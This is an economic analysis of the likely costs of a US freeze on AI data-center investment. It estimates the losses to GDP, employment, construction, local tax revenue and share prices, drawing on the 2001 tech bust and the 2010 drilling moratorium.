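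Money for new loans moves fastest. An insurance company that had planned to buy a data-center bond can buy another bond the same day, which lowers the interest rate other borrowers pay. But a developer who then decides to build apartments still needs a site, permits and a contractor, and may not start construction for a year or more. Much of the replacement building could therefore begin just as a one- to two-year freeze was ending.

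A short freeze with a known end would also give people less reason to move to other industries. Companies might pay to keep their sites and key staff, and suppliers might wait for orders to resume. This would make the restart easier but reduce what those industries gained in the meantime. Some of the lost investment would return after the freeze. A freeze without an end date, such as the one in the Senate bill, would encourage more people to leave for good.

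### Scaling the result to a freeze

Furman's bust returns data-center spending to its old trend. An investment freeze as broad as the Senate bill would remove the trend as well, or about 2.5 percent of GDP altogether. Furman did not simulate this, but a simple proportional scaling of his result gives

0.3 percent × 2.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.6 percent of GDP

That is about $200 billion a year, before any effect from falling share prices. If the AI stock gains also disappeared, as in Furman's bust scenario, the total loss would be about 0.9 percent of GDP, or $300 billion.

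The same scaling suggests that unemployment would rise by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points before stock effects, or very roughly 330,000 to 660,000 people in a labor force of about 170 million. The lower figure is based on the boom's effect so far, and the higher one on Furman's projection for the end of 2028, which assumes that spending stays at 1.6 percent of GDP above trend and so has longer to affect hiring.

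These figures depend heavily on the import share. With spending at 2.5 percent of GDP, the American-made part is 0.25 percent of GDP if 90 percent of the spending goes abroad and 1 percent if 60 percent does. A freeze would also eliminate much of the profit that American chip designers earn on chips made abroad, although shareholders would bear most of that loss and fewer workers would lose their wages.

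The cost also depends on how fast AI spending would have grown without the freeze. In one of Furman's projections, spending rises by another 0.5 percent of GDP each year, and the boom has raised GDP by about 0.7 percent by the end of 2028. Total data-center spending would then be close to 4 percent of GDP. If we scale this estimate up again, a freeze that began in early 2027 would leave GDP about 1 percent lower at the end of 2028 than if the boom had continued.

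Van Nieuwerburgh's Brookings Institution paper, *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), projects spending of a similar size. He estimates that a campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, and that the planned buildout would take $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. But the forecasting firm Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). If spending was about to fall anyway, a freeze would reduce output by less.

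None of this arithmetic covers the AI services that firms would lose in an operating shutdown.

### Why a freeze could do more damage than a bust

Companies that lose confidence in AI usually finish the buildings they have started. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics thinks this would soften a bust, EconoTimes reports. Data centers take a long time to build, so current projects would keep crews at work even if companies stopped planning new ones, provided demand for AI services held up. The Senate bill would halt current projects as well as new ones. Brown lists restrictions on data-center development as a separate risk to investment.

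A sudden stop would also hurt the economy before lower interest rates could help. Under the rule in Furman's simulation, the Fed makes only about half of its eventual rate adjustment in the first year. The actual Fed could move faster, as it did in 2001. But even an immediate rate cut takes many months to affect construction, so the first two or three quarters of a freeze would probably be worse than proportional scaling suggests.

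Rate cuts would also have to work entirely through other industries, because the law would forbid AI investment at any interest rate. In an ordinary slump, cheaper credit leads some of the companies that cut their spending to resume it. During a freeze, home builders, carmakers and other borrowers would have to replace all of the lost spending.

Inflation limits how much the Fed could do to support output. According to a November report in EconoTimes, October's inflation figures had focused attention on a larger rate increase in December. The Fed could first respond to a freeze by canceling planned increases, and the fall in demand would itself reduce inflation. But it would have less room to ease policy if prices kept rising for other reasons. An operating shutdown could be harder for the Fed to handle because firms that lost useful AI tools would face higher costs while output was falling.

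Congress could also support incomes. Bivens recommends more generous unemployment benefits, food assistance and child tax credits if a recession comes. He warns that the programs that expand automatically in a downturn are already too weak, and that cuts to food assistance and Medicaid will weaken them further. Because a freeze would be a deliberate policy, Congress could pass these measures along with it, before unemployment rises.

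The cost of uncertainty is harder to estimate. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) warns that a disorderly fall in financial markets would make people more uncertain, which by itself reduces spending. Even a firm that has nothing to do with AI may put off hiring if it does not know whether a freeze will last one year or five. The people in Furman's simulation learn only from past data, which include no government ban on a major category of investment. A fixed end date and clear exemptions would presumably reduce this cost.

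### Would there be a recession?

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate and finance, makes the strongest claim that the economy depends on this spending. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," he said in a Columbia Business School article. The article added that AI infrastructure was driving nearly all American growth by late 2025, which is similar to Furman's 92 percent. But it doesn't mention imports or the other investment that would have replaced AI, and growth has been much faster since, so the statement is weak evidence about what would happen now.

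Others have reached similar but more cautious conclusions. Pringle (2025), in *America is 'flirting with recession' if tech investment slows*, reported modeling by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics in October 2025. Bivens added the wealth effect to the AI investment above its normal level, rounded both up "aggressively", and got close to 1 percent of GDP. He thought losing that much demand quickly could bring the economy close to recession, though he did not think AI was keeping the country out of one.

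Byron Gangnes, an emeritus professor at the University of Hawaiʻi, obtained a similar range. He estimates that without AI investment and the related stock gains, growth over the past year would have been between half a percentage point and just over one point lower, and the country would probably not be in recession. But he also warns that a sharp fall in share prices could reduce consumer spending, disrupt investment plans and possibly cause a recession (University of Hawaiʻi, *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom*, 2026).

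Capital Economics is more optimistic. Its chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimates that a pullback would take only about 0.3 percentage points off growth, with more of the damage in Taiwan and Korea, which supply the equipment. Chinn also expects growth to stay positive. He reasons that the end of the boom would have little net effect on GDP if a dollar of lost investment and a dollar of lost imports have similar multipliers. He also found that if a recent fall in the stock market did not reverse, the resulting slowdown in consumer spending would not make GDP shrink. He calls this "a sort of consensus", but he is unsure what would happen if markets became disorderly.

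| Estimate | Event considered | Effect on growth | Recession? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | Boom ends and AI stock gains vanish | −0.5 points, then −0.25 | No |
| Shearing, in EconoTimes | AI pullback | About −0.3 points | No |
| Gangnes, in University of Hawaiʻi | Past year without AI investment and stock gains | −0.5 to just over −1 point | Probably not |
| Bivens | AI investment and wealth effects vanish quickly | Nearly −1 point, rounded up | Close to one |

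All four economists expect the freeze to reduce growth by about 1 percentage point or less, so their estimates differ less than the headlines suggest. They disagree mainly about how well the rest of the economy could absorb the loss.

A freeze would concentrate that loss in a short period. Suppose the entire American-made part of the spending, about 0.6 percent of GDP, disappeared in one quarter. That would take about 2.5 percentage points off the quarter's annualized growth. If the economy would otherwise have grown at a 2 percent rate, it would shrink at a rate of about 0.5 percent. If it would have grown at 2.9 percent, the forecast Chinn reported for the fourth quarter of 2026, growth would remain slightly positive. Growth would then resume from a lower level, unless falling share prices or canceled hiring reduced output further in the next quarter. An investment freeze alone would therefore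 probably not cause a recession by the usual rule of thumb, which is two consecutive quarters of falling output, but a freeze with a stock-market crash could. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) projects substantial cuts in consumer spending if shares fall by 25 to 50 percent.

Job growth has less room to absorb the loss than output growth does. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public*, reports that employers have been adding only about 50,000 jobs a month. If unemployment rose over a year by the 330,000 to 660,000 people estimated above, the increase would average about 28,000 to 55,000 a month, which would cancel more than half of current job growth and perhaps all of it.

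### The technology bust of 2000–2002

The last time American firms sharply reduced their technology spending was after the dot-com boom. Business investment in information-processing equipment and software fell from nearly 5 percent of GDP in 2000 to nearly 4 percent in 2002, a drop of about one percentage point. The official statistics for the economy in those years, some of them rounded, look like this:

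| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | 4.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Growth of real business investment | 9% | −2% | −7% | 2% |
| Average unemployment rate | 4.0% | 4.7% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Fed's policy rate at year-end | 6.5% | 1.75% | 1.25% | 1.0% |

The official recession lasted only eight months, from March to November 2001. In the revised data, GDP did not shrink for two quarters in a row, and by early 2002 it was above its previous peak. But employment kept falling until August 2003, by which time employers had cut about 2.7 million jobs, or 2 percent of the total, and it did not regain its old level until early 2005. Real business investment also took until about 2005 to recover.

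If two-thirds of the technology that companies stopped buying was American-made, the direct loss was about 0.7 percent of GDP over two years, close to the 0.6 percent a freeze would remove. Growth fell by about three percentage points in 2001, so a forecast based only on technology spending and a multiplier of about one would have badly underestimated the slowdown.

The 2001 recession cannot be attributed entirely to the technology bust. The Fed had raised interest rates in 1999 and 2000, share prices collapsed, firms cut other investment too, and the September 11 attacks disrupted travel and trade. But a fall in share prices and a wider loss of business confidence could easily accompany a freeze as well, so the 2001 recession is a reason to treat Furman's half a point as the milder end of the range.

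The economy also had a great deal of help from policy. The Fed cut its rate by 4.75 percentage points during 2001, and Congress cut taxes. Krugman observes in *Warning* that the rate cuts briefly lifted technology shares but did not stop the bubble from deflating. They did support housing, which kept growing through the recession. The Fed might hesitate to cut as much now, because inflation is above its target.

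Two other differences make the present economy less vulnerable. Shearing notes that American equipment production was more important in the dot-com boom, so canceled orders hit more American factories. Krugman's comparison of the two booms suggests another difference. Money from abroad financed much of the 1990s technology boom, and other investment rose alongside it. This time other investment has fallen, so more of it could return if interest rates came down. However, the dot-com companies had raised much of their money by selling shares, and Bivens argues that this kept their failures from spreading through the financial system because few lenders lost money. AI companies now rely more on debt, so that protection is weaker.

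If a two-year freeze followed the course of the 2001 downturn, GDP would be above its old peak when the freeze ended, but employers would still be cutting jobs.

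## Data-center construction, building workers and local economies

Each dollar frozen would cost the American economy more in construction than in any other part of the buildout. Given the import shares in Furman's simulation, stopping $100 million of construction would cost American firms and workers about $90 million of business, while stopping $100 million of computer purchases would cost them about $10 million.

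Construction is mostly domestic because the work happens on site and concrete and gravel are too heavy to ship far. Electrical equipment is the main exception. Many large transformers come from abroad, and an AI campus needs more of them than an office block, so Furman's 10 percent import share for construction may be a little low.

### The size of the construction boom

In October 2026, spending on data-center construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Peck (2026) in *Data center boom stays red-hot*. The figure covers the buildings, including their wiring and cooling, but not the servers. The rate was 8 percent higher than in September and 94 percent higher than a year earlier. Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade group Associated Builders and Contractors, said approved projects would sustain spending for "the next few quarters".

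The Census Bureau classes data centers as offices, and they now make up more than two-thirds of private office construction, up from 11 percent before the pandemic. They make up about 13 percent of all private nonresidential construction. The bureau put private nonresidential spending at $790.6 billion in September, and it rose another 1 percent in October, according to Obando's *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (2026). Adding public projects such as roads and schools brings the total to about $1.3 trillion, the August figure in Contractor's *Data Center Boom Drives Nonresidential Construction Growth in August* (2026), and lowers the data-center share to 8 percent. Including housing as well lowers it to about 5 percent.

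Construction spending outside data centers fell by about $100 billion in the year to September. Total construction spending fell by $60 billion, even though data-center spending rose by more than $40 billion.

Excluding imports, data-center construction is worth about $95 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of GDP. Construction is only an eighth of the $840 billion that companies spend on data centers and their equipment. But if a quarter of that total is American-made, as Furman assumes for the AI buildout, construction accounts for nearly half of the American-made part.

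### What a campus costs

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost of a campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 households use. Multiplying that cost by five gives his figure of $41 billion for one gigawatt. The last column below is calculated using Furman's import shares for construction and computers.

| | 200 megawatts | One gigawatt | American-made part of one gigawatt |
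|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | $2.2 billion | $11 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Power supply | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Chips, servers and networking | $5.6 billion | $28 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion | $14.5 billion |

Buildings and power make up a third of the cost of a new campus but four-fifths of its American-made part. On these figures, 35 percent of a new campus is American-made. Furman's figure is lower, at 25 percent, partly because companies also put new servers into existing buildings.

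Van Nieuwerburgh projects that companies will complete 183 gigawatts of American data-center capacity by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the first 183 would cost about $7.5 trillion. The remaining $2.8 trillion of his $10.3 trillion total would presumably go to campuses still under construction in 2032. Relative to the size of the economy, the $10.3 trillion would be a larger investment than the American canal, railroad or highway booms.

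Builders are not yet working at the projected pace, which averages about 23 gigawatts a year. At $11 billion per gigawatt, October's rate of spending would pay for buildings to house roughly 10 gigawatts a year. A freeze would cost much less if shortages of power or electricians would have kept the buildout well below the projection anyway.

### How plans become buildings

Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, worked out how fast announced data centers turn into spending. They used records of individual projects from Dodge Construction Network, a company whose data the Census Bureau also uses. Their method needs three numbers:

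- The abandonment rate. Developers dropped 33 percent of plans before construction began.
- The time from plan to start. This averaged 11 months, or 15 months for projects worth more than $250 million.
- The time from start to completion. This averaged 9 months for all projects and 20 months for the large ones.

Building time rises with cost roughly as follows:

months to build ≈ 19 + 2.15 × ln(cost in billions of dollars)

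A $1 billion project therefore takes about 19 months, and Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus would take about 24. The team then spreads each project's cost evenly over its building time, so the $1 billion project adds about $53 million of investment a month. Total investment for each month is the sum across all projects under way.

Spreading a project's spending evenly over its duration is a compromise, because most construction work happens early and servers arrive later. On very large projects that take more than three years, builders typically do about half of the construction work in the first year and 90 percent by the end of the second.

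The team used plans that existed in September 2025 to predict that data-center investment, including equipment, would reach $370 billion a year by the second quarter of 2026. In their middle scenario, it would reach $464 billion by the fourth quarter. Furman's figure for the third quarter, about $440 billion above the old trend, fits that path well, although he also counts communications equipment.

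Even in their most pessimistic scenario, an ordinary bust would reach building sites slowly. If companies announced new projects at only a quarter of the 2024–25 pace, investment would still be at an annual rate of about $360 billion at the end of 2027, down from $413 billion a year earlier. Developers already had more than $1 trillion of projects planned, and about $670 billion of that would go ahead at the usual abandonment rate.

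The team also found that total investment depends heavily on a few very large projects. Their estimate for the second quarter of 2026 ranged from about $240 billion to $450 billion, depending mainly on which projects the developers abandoned. Exempting even a handful of the largest sites would therefore remove much of a freeze's effect on spending and much of its cost.

### Planned, half-built and nearly finished sites

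A freeze would reduce construction much more if it also stopped projects already under way. If every site takes 20 months, builders have started sites at a steady pace, and the government bans only new starts, construction would decline gradually as crews finished their current projects. At October's rate of spending, that ban would remove about $32 billion of construction in the first year and $123 billion over two years. A ban that also stopped current projects, as the Senate bill would, would remove $105 billion in the first year and $210 billion over two years. The actual difference between the two bans would probably be larger, because building has grown so fast that an unusually large share of sites are in their early months.

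Projects still in planning would lose the least time. A company that files a plan on the day a freeze begins would not normally break ground for about a year. If the freeze lasted a year and the company kept working on permits and designs, the project might start almost on schedule. An open-ended freeze would push the abandonment rate above a third.

Halfway through the 24-month construction of an $8.2 billion campus, builders have done about 70 percent of the local work if construction is front-loaded, as it is on very large projects. Most of the servers have yet to arrive. A freeze at that point would cancel or delay about $1.3 billion of American-made work, compared with $2.9 billion if it came before construction began. A freeze four months before completion might cancel or delay $0.4 billion.

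The owner, by contrast, loses more the later a freeze comes. Before construction, the owner has spent money on little more than land, designs and deposits. Near the end, the building earns nothing while interest on the loans builds up, and any chips already delivered lose value in storage. A half-built site also needs guards and weatherproofing, and an inspector may order some of the work redone before construction resumes.

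A government that wanted to limit job losses would let builders finish their sites. But that would add computing capacity during the freeze unless the government stopped owners from installing chips. This combination would protect most of the building jobs but leave owners paying for empty halls.

### How many workers would lose their jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not count construction workers by the type of building they work on, so the number building data centers has to be estimated from spending. The construction industry employs a little over 8 million people. If data-center construction needs as many workers per dollar as other construction, its 5 percent share of construction spending supports about 400,000 jobs.

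That figure is probably too high, because much of a data center's budget goes to generators, chillers and switchgear. Employment at a single site implies a much lower figure. In late 2025, more than 6,000 people were working on the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which is used by OpenAI and designed for about 1.2 gigawatts. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, its buildings would cost about $13 billion. If 6,000 people worked there for two years, each $1 billion of construction required about 900 worker-years, which implies about 100,000 jobs at the present rate of spending. This estimate leaves out designers, office staff and workers in the factories that make prefabricated parts.

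A full stop would therefore put between 100,000 and 400,000 building workers out of their current jobs. The earlier estimate of 330,000 to 660,000 additional unemployed people under an investment freeze already includes those who would not find other work, so adding the two figures would double-count them.

Many laid-off building workers would find other jobs. American construction firms hire roughly 300,000 people in an ordinary month, mostly to replace workers who have left. At the start of 2026, 63 percent of contractors expected to add staff that year, according to Construction Owners' *construction outlook mixed for 2026 as data centers lead growth*. Associated General Contractors of America's *Construction Spending Climbs in August From July but Trails Year-ago Level* (2026) still listed limited labor availability among the industry's risks in October.

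But contractors can be short of electricians while having little work for anyone else. The same association's September release, *Construction Spending Declines In July From June And A Year Earlier* (2026), describes soft demand for most types of project. Contractors' backlog of work fell in October, which Basu attributes largely to worsening prospects for the 88 percent of contractors without a data-center contract (Obando, 2026, *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October*). Contractor's *ABC Construction Backlog Falls to 8.1 Months in October* (2026) reports the total backlog as 8.1 months. The infrastructure backlog was the lowest since May 2025, but the backlog for heavy industry, which employs many of the same trades as data centers, was at a 15-month high.

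Ken Simonson, chief economist of Associated General Contractors, says that other projects are "being held back". A freeze would let some of them go ahead if data centers are holding them back by crowding out other borrowers and bidding up wages, but few if the cause is tariffs or weak demand.

As a rough guess, other employers might take on half of the displaced workers within a year, which would leave 50,000 to 200,000 still looking for work. Electricians and pipefitters would do best. Workers in remote places would have to move, and some would have to accept lower pay, because data-center builders have often paid extra to attract crews quickly.

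### Towns that depend on data centers

Building a data center takes many more people than running one. A 2024 study of Virginia by the state legislature's audit commission found that a typical building needs up to about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running. Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, point out that data-center investment directly adds to output only during construction.

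An investment freeze would do the most harm in small communities with a large site under construction. Meta's campus in Richland Parish, a rural part of Louisiana with about 20,000 residents, was expected to need 5,000 workers at the peak of construction and to create about 500 permanent jobs. Construction crews rent rooms, eat out and pay sales tax. If they left, landlords and restaurant owners who had borrowed to expand would lose customers within weeks.

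Places with established data centers would lose money more slowly, as property tax revenue fell. In five localities with mature data-center industries, the Virginia commission found that data centers supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. The highest share was in Loudoun County, outside Washington, where much of the money comes from a tax on the computers inside the buildings.

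Computers lose taxable value quickly, so an investment freeze would reduce the revenue from taxing them even if every data center kept running. Suppose a county values a server at 50 percent of its purchase price in its first year, 40 percent in the second, and so on down to a minimum of 10 percent. Suppose also that data-center owners there have equal numbers of servers in each of their first five years. If they kept those servers but bought no new ones, the taxable value would fall by 27 percent after one year and 47 percent after two. A county that got a quarter of its revenue from taxing servers would then have lost about 12 percent of the total, and would have to cut services or raise other taxes.

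An operating shutdown would reduce revenue faster. Owners would still owe tax on idle property, but they could argue that a building they are not allowed to use is worth much less.

State governments would lose less, and some might gain. More than thirty states exempt data-center equipment from sales tax, so they collect little when companies buy servers. If companies spent that money on taxable goods instead, a freeze could raise sales-tax revenue. Counties that had already paid for roads, water pipes or schools expecting a new campus would have no similar gain to offset their losses.

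### The 2010 drilling moratorium

The United States has stopped part of an industry for safety reasons before. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven people and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. In late May, the federal government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, which idled 33 rigs. A judge blocked the order in June, and the Interior Department issued a new one in July. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar lifted it on 12 October, about seven weeks early.

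The moratorium resembled an investment freeze more than an operating shutdown. It stopped companies from drilling new deepwater wells, but existing wells continued to produce oil.

Officials and economists expected thousands of job losses:

| Forecast in 2010 | Expected job losses |
|---|---|
| Interior Department, internal estimate, July | About 23,000 |
| Joseph Mason, Louisiana State University, July | About 8,000 in the Gulf states, 12,000 nationally |
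| Federal interagency report, September | 8,000 to 12,000 on the Gulf Coast, temporarily |

There were far fewer layoffs than most people had feared. The New York Times reported in late August 2010 that oil-related unemployment claims along the Gulf Coast were in the hundreds and that only two of the 33 rigs had left. BP, which had leased the Deepwater Horizon, set up a $100 million fund for laid-off rig workers, but only a few hundred people applied in the first round.

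In a 2014 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Harvard economist Joseph Aldy compared employment and wages in Gulf Coast counties with those in places that the spill and the moratorium had not affected. Employment and wages rose in the Louisiana parishes most dependent on oil, where forecasters had expected the worst losses. Employment fell along part of Florida's coast, which depended on tourism.

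The forecasts were too high partly because economists assumed that employers would lay people off in proportion to their lost business. Mason estimated how much spending would disappear and used multipliers to convert it into lost jobs. But many rig owners kept their workers, because they expected drilling to resume within months and trained crews are hard to replace. They used the time for repairs and upgrades, which also kept shipyards busy.

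BP offset some of the damage by hiring thousands of people and boats for the cleanup and compensating local businesses. Aldy measured the combined effect of the spill, the cleanup and the moratorium. He found that job losses did not outweigh the other effects, as many officials had feared they would, but the moratorium by itself may still have eliminated jobs.

Building contractors would be less likely than rig owners to keep idle crews, because they usually hire for a particular project and few could pay wages for one or two years without income. A freeze would also affect at least ten times as many workers as in the September 2010 forecast, and no company would be spending billions on a cleanup in the same towns, as BP did. The government could replace part of that spending by paying to keep crews together or by bringing forward work on schools and power lines. Without such spending, the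 drilling moratorium is a reason to reduce the usual multiplier estimates somewhat, but not to expect employment to rise.

The halt in drilling also lasted longer than the moratorium itself. Regulators had written stricter safety rules, and they approved the first new deepwater well of the kind the moratorium had stopped only at the end of February 2011, more than four months after Salazar lifted it. Data-center builders could face a similar delay if a freeze ended with new safety rules and thousands of sites applied for approval at once.

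## Share prices, household spending and AI debt

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) estimates that AI companies make up about half of the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, up from about a quarter in 2022. The report takes its list of AI companies from the holdings of AI-focused investment funds. This broad list includes Alphabet, which still earns most of its money from advertising.

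Furman uses a narrower group of seven companies. Their value has more than tripled since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. They account for about two-fifths of the total increase in American share values. Those figures imply that the seven now make up roughly a quarter of the market. Many people who have never used AI own these shares through their pension funds, so a freeze would reduce their savings too.

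### What a delay does to a share price

A share is worth what investors expect it to pay them in future, with later payments counting for less. If investors want a return of 8 percent a year, $108 due in a year is worth $100 today. A payment of C dollars that arrives in t years is worth

C ÷ (1 + r)^t

where r is the return investors require. The value of a company is the sum of these amounts over all its future payments. If a freeze pushes every payment back by T years, each term in the sum shrinks by the same factor, (1 + r)^T, and so does the total:

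fall in value = 1 − (1 + r)^−T

If investors require an annual return of 8 percent, a one-year delay lowers the present value by about 7 percent and a two-year delay by about 14 percent. If they require 12 percent, as they might from a riskier company, a two-year delay lowers it by 20 percent.

This formula assumes that the payments arrive late but in full. Investors would also worry that the freeze might never end. If a is the part of a company's value that rests on AI, and p is the chance that the freeze becomes permanent and makes that part worthless, then

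expected fall = a × [p + (1 − p) × (1 − (1 + r)^−T)]

Suppose half of a company's value rests on AI, the freeze is meant to last two years, and investors see a 30 percent chance that it becomes permanent. The AI half has a 30 percent chance of losing all its value and a 70 percent chance of losing 14 percent. Its expected loss is 40 percent, so the company loses 20 percent of its value. The table shows other cases, all with half the company's value resting on AI and a required return of 8 percent.

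| Chance that the freeze becomes permanent | One-year freeze | Two-year freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 7% |
| 10% | 8% | 11% |
| 30% | 18% | 20% |
| 50% | 27% | 29% |

Share prices depend much less on how long the freeze lasts than on whether investors believe it will end. A second year takes a further 2 to 3 percentage points off the value of AI shares, while a 30 percent chance that the freeze is permanent takes off about 13. If AI companies are worth $35 trillion, 13 points is about $4.5 trillion. A fixed end date, which the Senate bill lacks, would spare shareholders much of that loss if they believed it.

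The formula is probably too pessimistic about how an investment freeze would affect companies that already own many data centers. Those data centers would keep earning money even if the freeze were permanent, and the companies might be able to charge more because nobody could add capacity. They would also postpone the cost of new data centers along with the income from them.

The formula underestimates the losses of companies that have already invested. Suppose a company has paid $90 million for a data center whose future income is worth $100 million. If a freeze delays that income by two years, the income's value falls to $86 million, and an expected profit of $10 million becomes a loss of $4 million.

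Debt magnifies the loss again. If a company has assets worth $100 million and owes $60 million, its shareholders' stake is worth $40 million. A two-year delay lowers the value of the assets by $14 million but doesn't reduce the debt, so the shareholders lose 35 percent of their stake.

### From share prices to household spending

People tend to spend more when their shares rise and less when they fall, which economists call the wealth effect. *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026), by two economists at France's central bank, estimates how American consumer spending responded to incomes, credit, unemployment, share prices and wealth between 1990 and 2019. It applies the results to 2025, when spending rose by 2.1 percent, and attributes about half of that growth to rising wealth. According to Econbrowser, the paper's estimate implies that households spend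 about 2.7 cents a year more for each extra dollar of share wealth.

To apply this to a freeze, suppose that American shares are worth $70 trillion and AI companies make up half of that. If a freeze cut the value of AI companies by 20 percent, shareholders would lose $7 trillion. If other shares fell by about 9 percent in sympathy, they would lose another $3 trillion. Households would then reduce their annual spending by

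$10 trillion × 0.027 = $270 billion

or about 0.8 percent of GDP. A 2021 study by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek, which compared American counties with different amounts of share wealth, put the effect at 3.2 cents per dollar. That would raise the loss of spending to $320 billion. On the other hand, foreigners own roughly a fifth of American shares. If they bore a fifth of the loss, the fall in American spending would be about $215 billion at 2.7 cents, or 0.6 percent of GDP.

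Even without a crash, a freeze could slow the economy by stopping share prices from rising. In August, Econbrowser calculated that if households' real wealth did not grow in 2026, after growing 5 percent in 2025, consumption growth would be about one percentage point lower and GDP growth about two-thirds of a point lower.

These are first-round effects. In Furman's simulation, which allows for imports and the Fed's response, the AI stock gains added only about 0.3 percent to GDP. Replacing that figure with the 0.6 to 0.8 percent from the $10 trillion example raises the estimated total loss from a broad investment freeze from about 0.9 percent of GDP to between 1.2 and 1.4 percent, before the Fed responds to the fall in consumer spending.

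The total cost should not include the $10 trillion fall in share value. Share prices would fall because AI profits would arrive later or not at all, so adding that fall to the lost AI output would count much of the same loss twice. Some of the loss is also a transfer from current shareholders to later buyers, such as a 30-year-old saving for retirement, who could buy the same shares for less.

The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the country's shares, and rich people usually change their spending less for each dollar they gain or lose, so Bigot and Espic treat the richest fifth separately. Suppose the richest tenth lose $9 trillion and cut their spending by 2 cents per dollar lost, while everyone else loses $1 trillion and cuts by 9 cents. Total spending still falls by $270 billion, an average of 2.7 cents per dollar, but a third of the cut comes from people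 who bore only a tenth of the loss. If AI shares are even more concentrated among the very rich than other shares are, 2.7 cents is too high an estimate for a freeze.

**How fast prices fall.** Households usually take a year or two to fully adjust their spending to a change in share prices, partly because they wait to see whether it will last. On 19 October 1987, American shares lost about a fifth of their value, yet the economy grew by about 4 percent the following year. Shareholders might also keep up their spending during a freeze if they trusted its end date. But Bigot and Espic warn that a sharp fall could reduce spending quickly, especially if lenders became more cautious and people lost confidence at the same time.

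A fall in share prices would force some funds to sell at once. The Bank of England notes the rapid growth of leveraged exchange-traded funds, which use borrowing or derivatives to multiply the daily return on shares. A fund with $100 of its investors' money might hold $200 of shares. If shares fall by 10 percent, it has $180 of shares but only $80 of its investors' money. To return to a two-to-one ratio, it must sell $20 of shares while prices are falling. American funds of this kind hold only about $200 billion, compared with $15 trillion in ordinary share funds, so they would worsen a crash but could hardly cause one alone.

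Share prices would fall as soon as investors thought a freeze was more likely, so household spending could start to weaken while Congress was still debating the law.

### The sell-off of 5 November 2026

Investors got a chance to react to something like this two days after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress and voters approved dozens of limits on data centers. The S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent on 5 November, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. The Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology companies, fell 5.5 percent. The Nasdaq 100, made up of the biggest of them, fell 6.4 percent and lost $2.5 trillion in value. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) gives these closing figures for companies in the AI supply chain:

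| Type of company | Fall on 5 November |
|---|---|
| Chip designers | Nvidia 9%, AMD 17% |
| "Neoclouds", smaller firms that rent out AI computing power | CoreWeave 10%, Nebius 15% |
| Other data-center operators | Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN, more than 14% each |
| Power and power equipment | Constellation Energy 2.5%, GE Vernova 7.4% |
| Hyperscalers | Amazon 2.2%, Alphabet 2.2%, Microsoft 3.6% |

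If the $2.5 trillion loss had lasted and fallen entirely on American households, they would have cut their spending by about $68 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of GDP.

It is tempting to use these falls to work out what a freeze would do to share prices, but investors were not reacting to a freeze. They were reacting to a change in the odds of various restrictions, so

fall in price ≈ rise in the probability of an event × loss if it happens

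A 9 percent fall in Nvidia's share price does not by itself show what investors expected. They could have seen a 30-percentage-point rise in the chance of a freeze that would cut the company's value by 30 percent, or they could have become sure of a slowdown that would cut it by 9 percent.

Analysts appear to expect a slowdown. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes a note in which Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives estimated that companies would drop at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States. He still expected the large technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. UBS thought that construction pauses might put about 30 percent of the capacity due in 2028 at risk. A national freeze would stop all new capacity.

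Investors could also assume that some of the lost construction would move abroad. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said the day before that every hyperscaler was considering whether to build outside the United States. Building abroad would reduce chip companies' losses from an American freeze, unless the law also restricted their exports, as the Senate bill would.

The elections were not the only cause of the fall in share prices. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a* (2026) reported that investors were already worried about the return on AI spending and about neoclouds' ability to raise money after interest rates rose in late summer. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value since 6 October, and most of that fall came before 5 November. Later in November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion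 in market value in a single week, which no election explained, before prices partly recovered.

The differences between companies' share price falls are more informative than the size of the overall fall. An investment freeze would hurt chip designers most because they would lose their orders, and their shares were among those that fell most. It would do much less harm to hyperscalers, which have other businesses and many finished data centers, and their shares fell least. Neoclouds also own working data centers, but their shares fell almost as much as those of chip designers, probably because neoclouds rely so heavily on borrowing.

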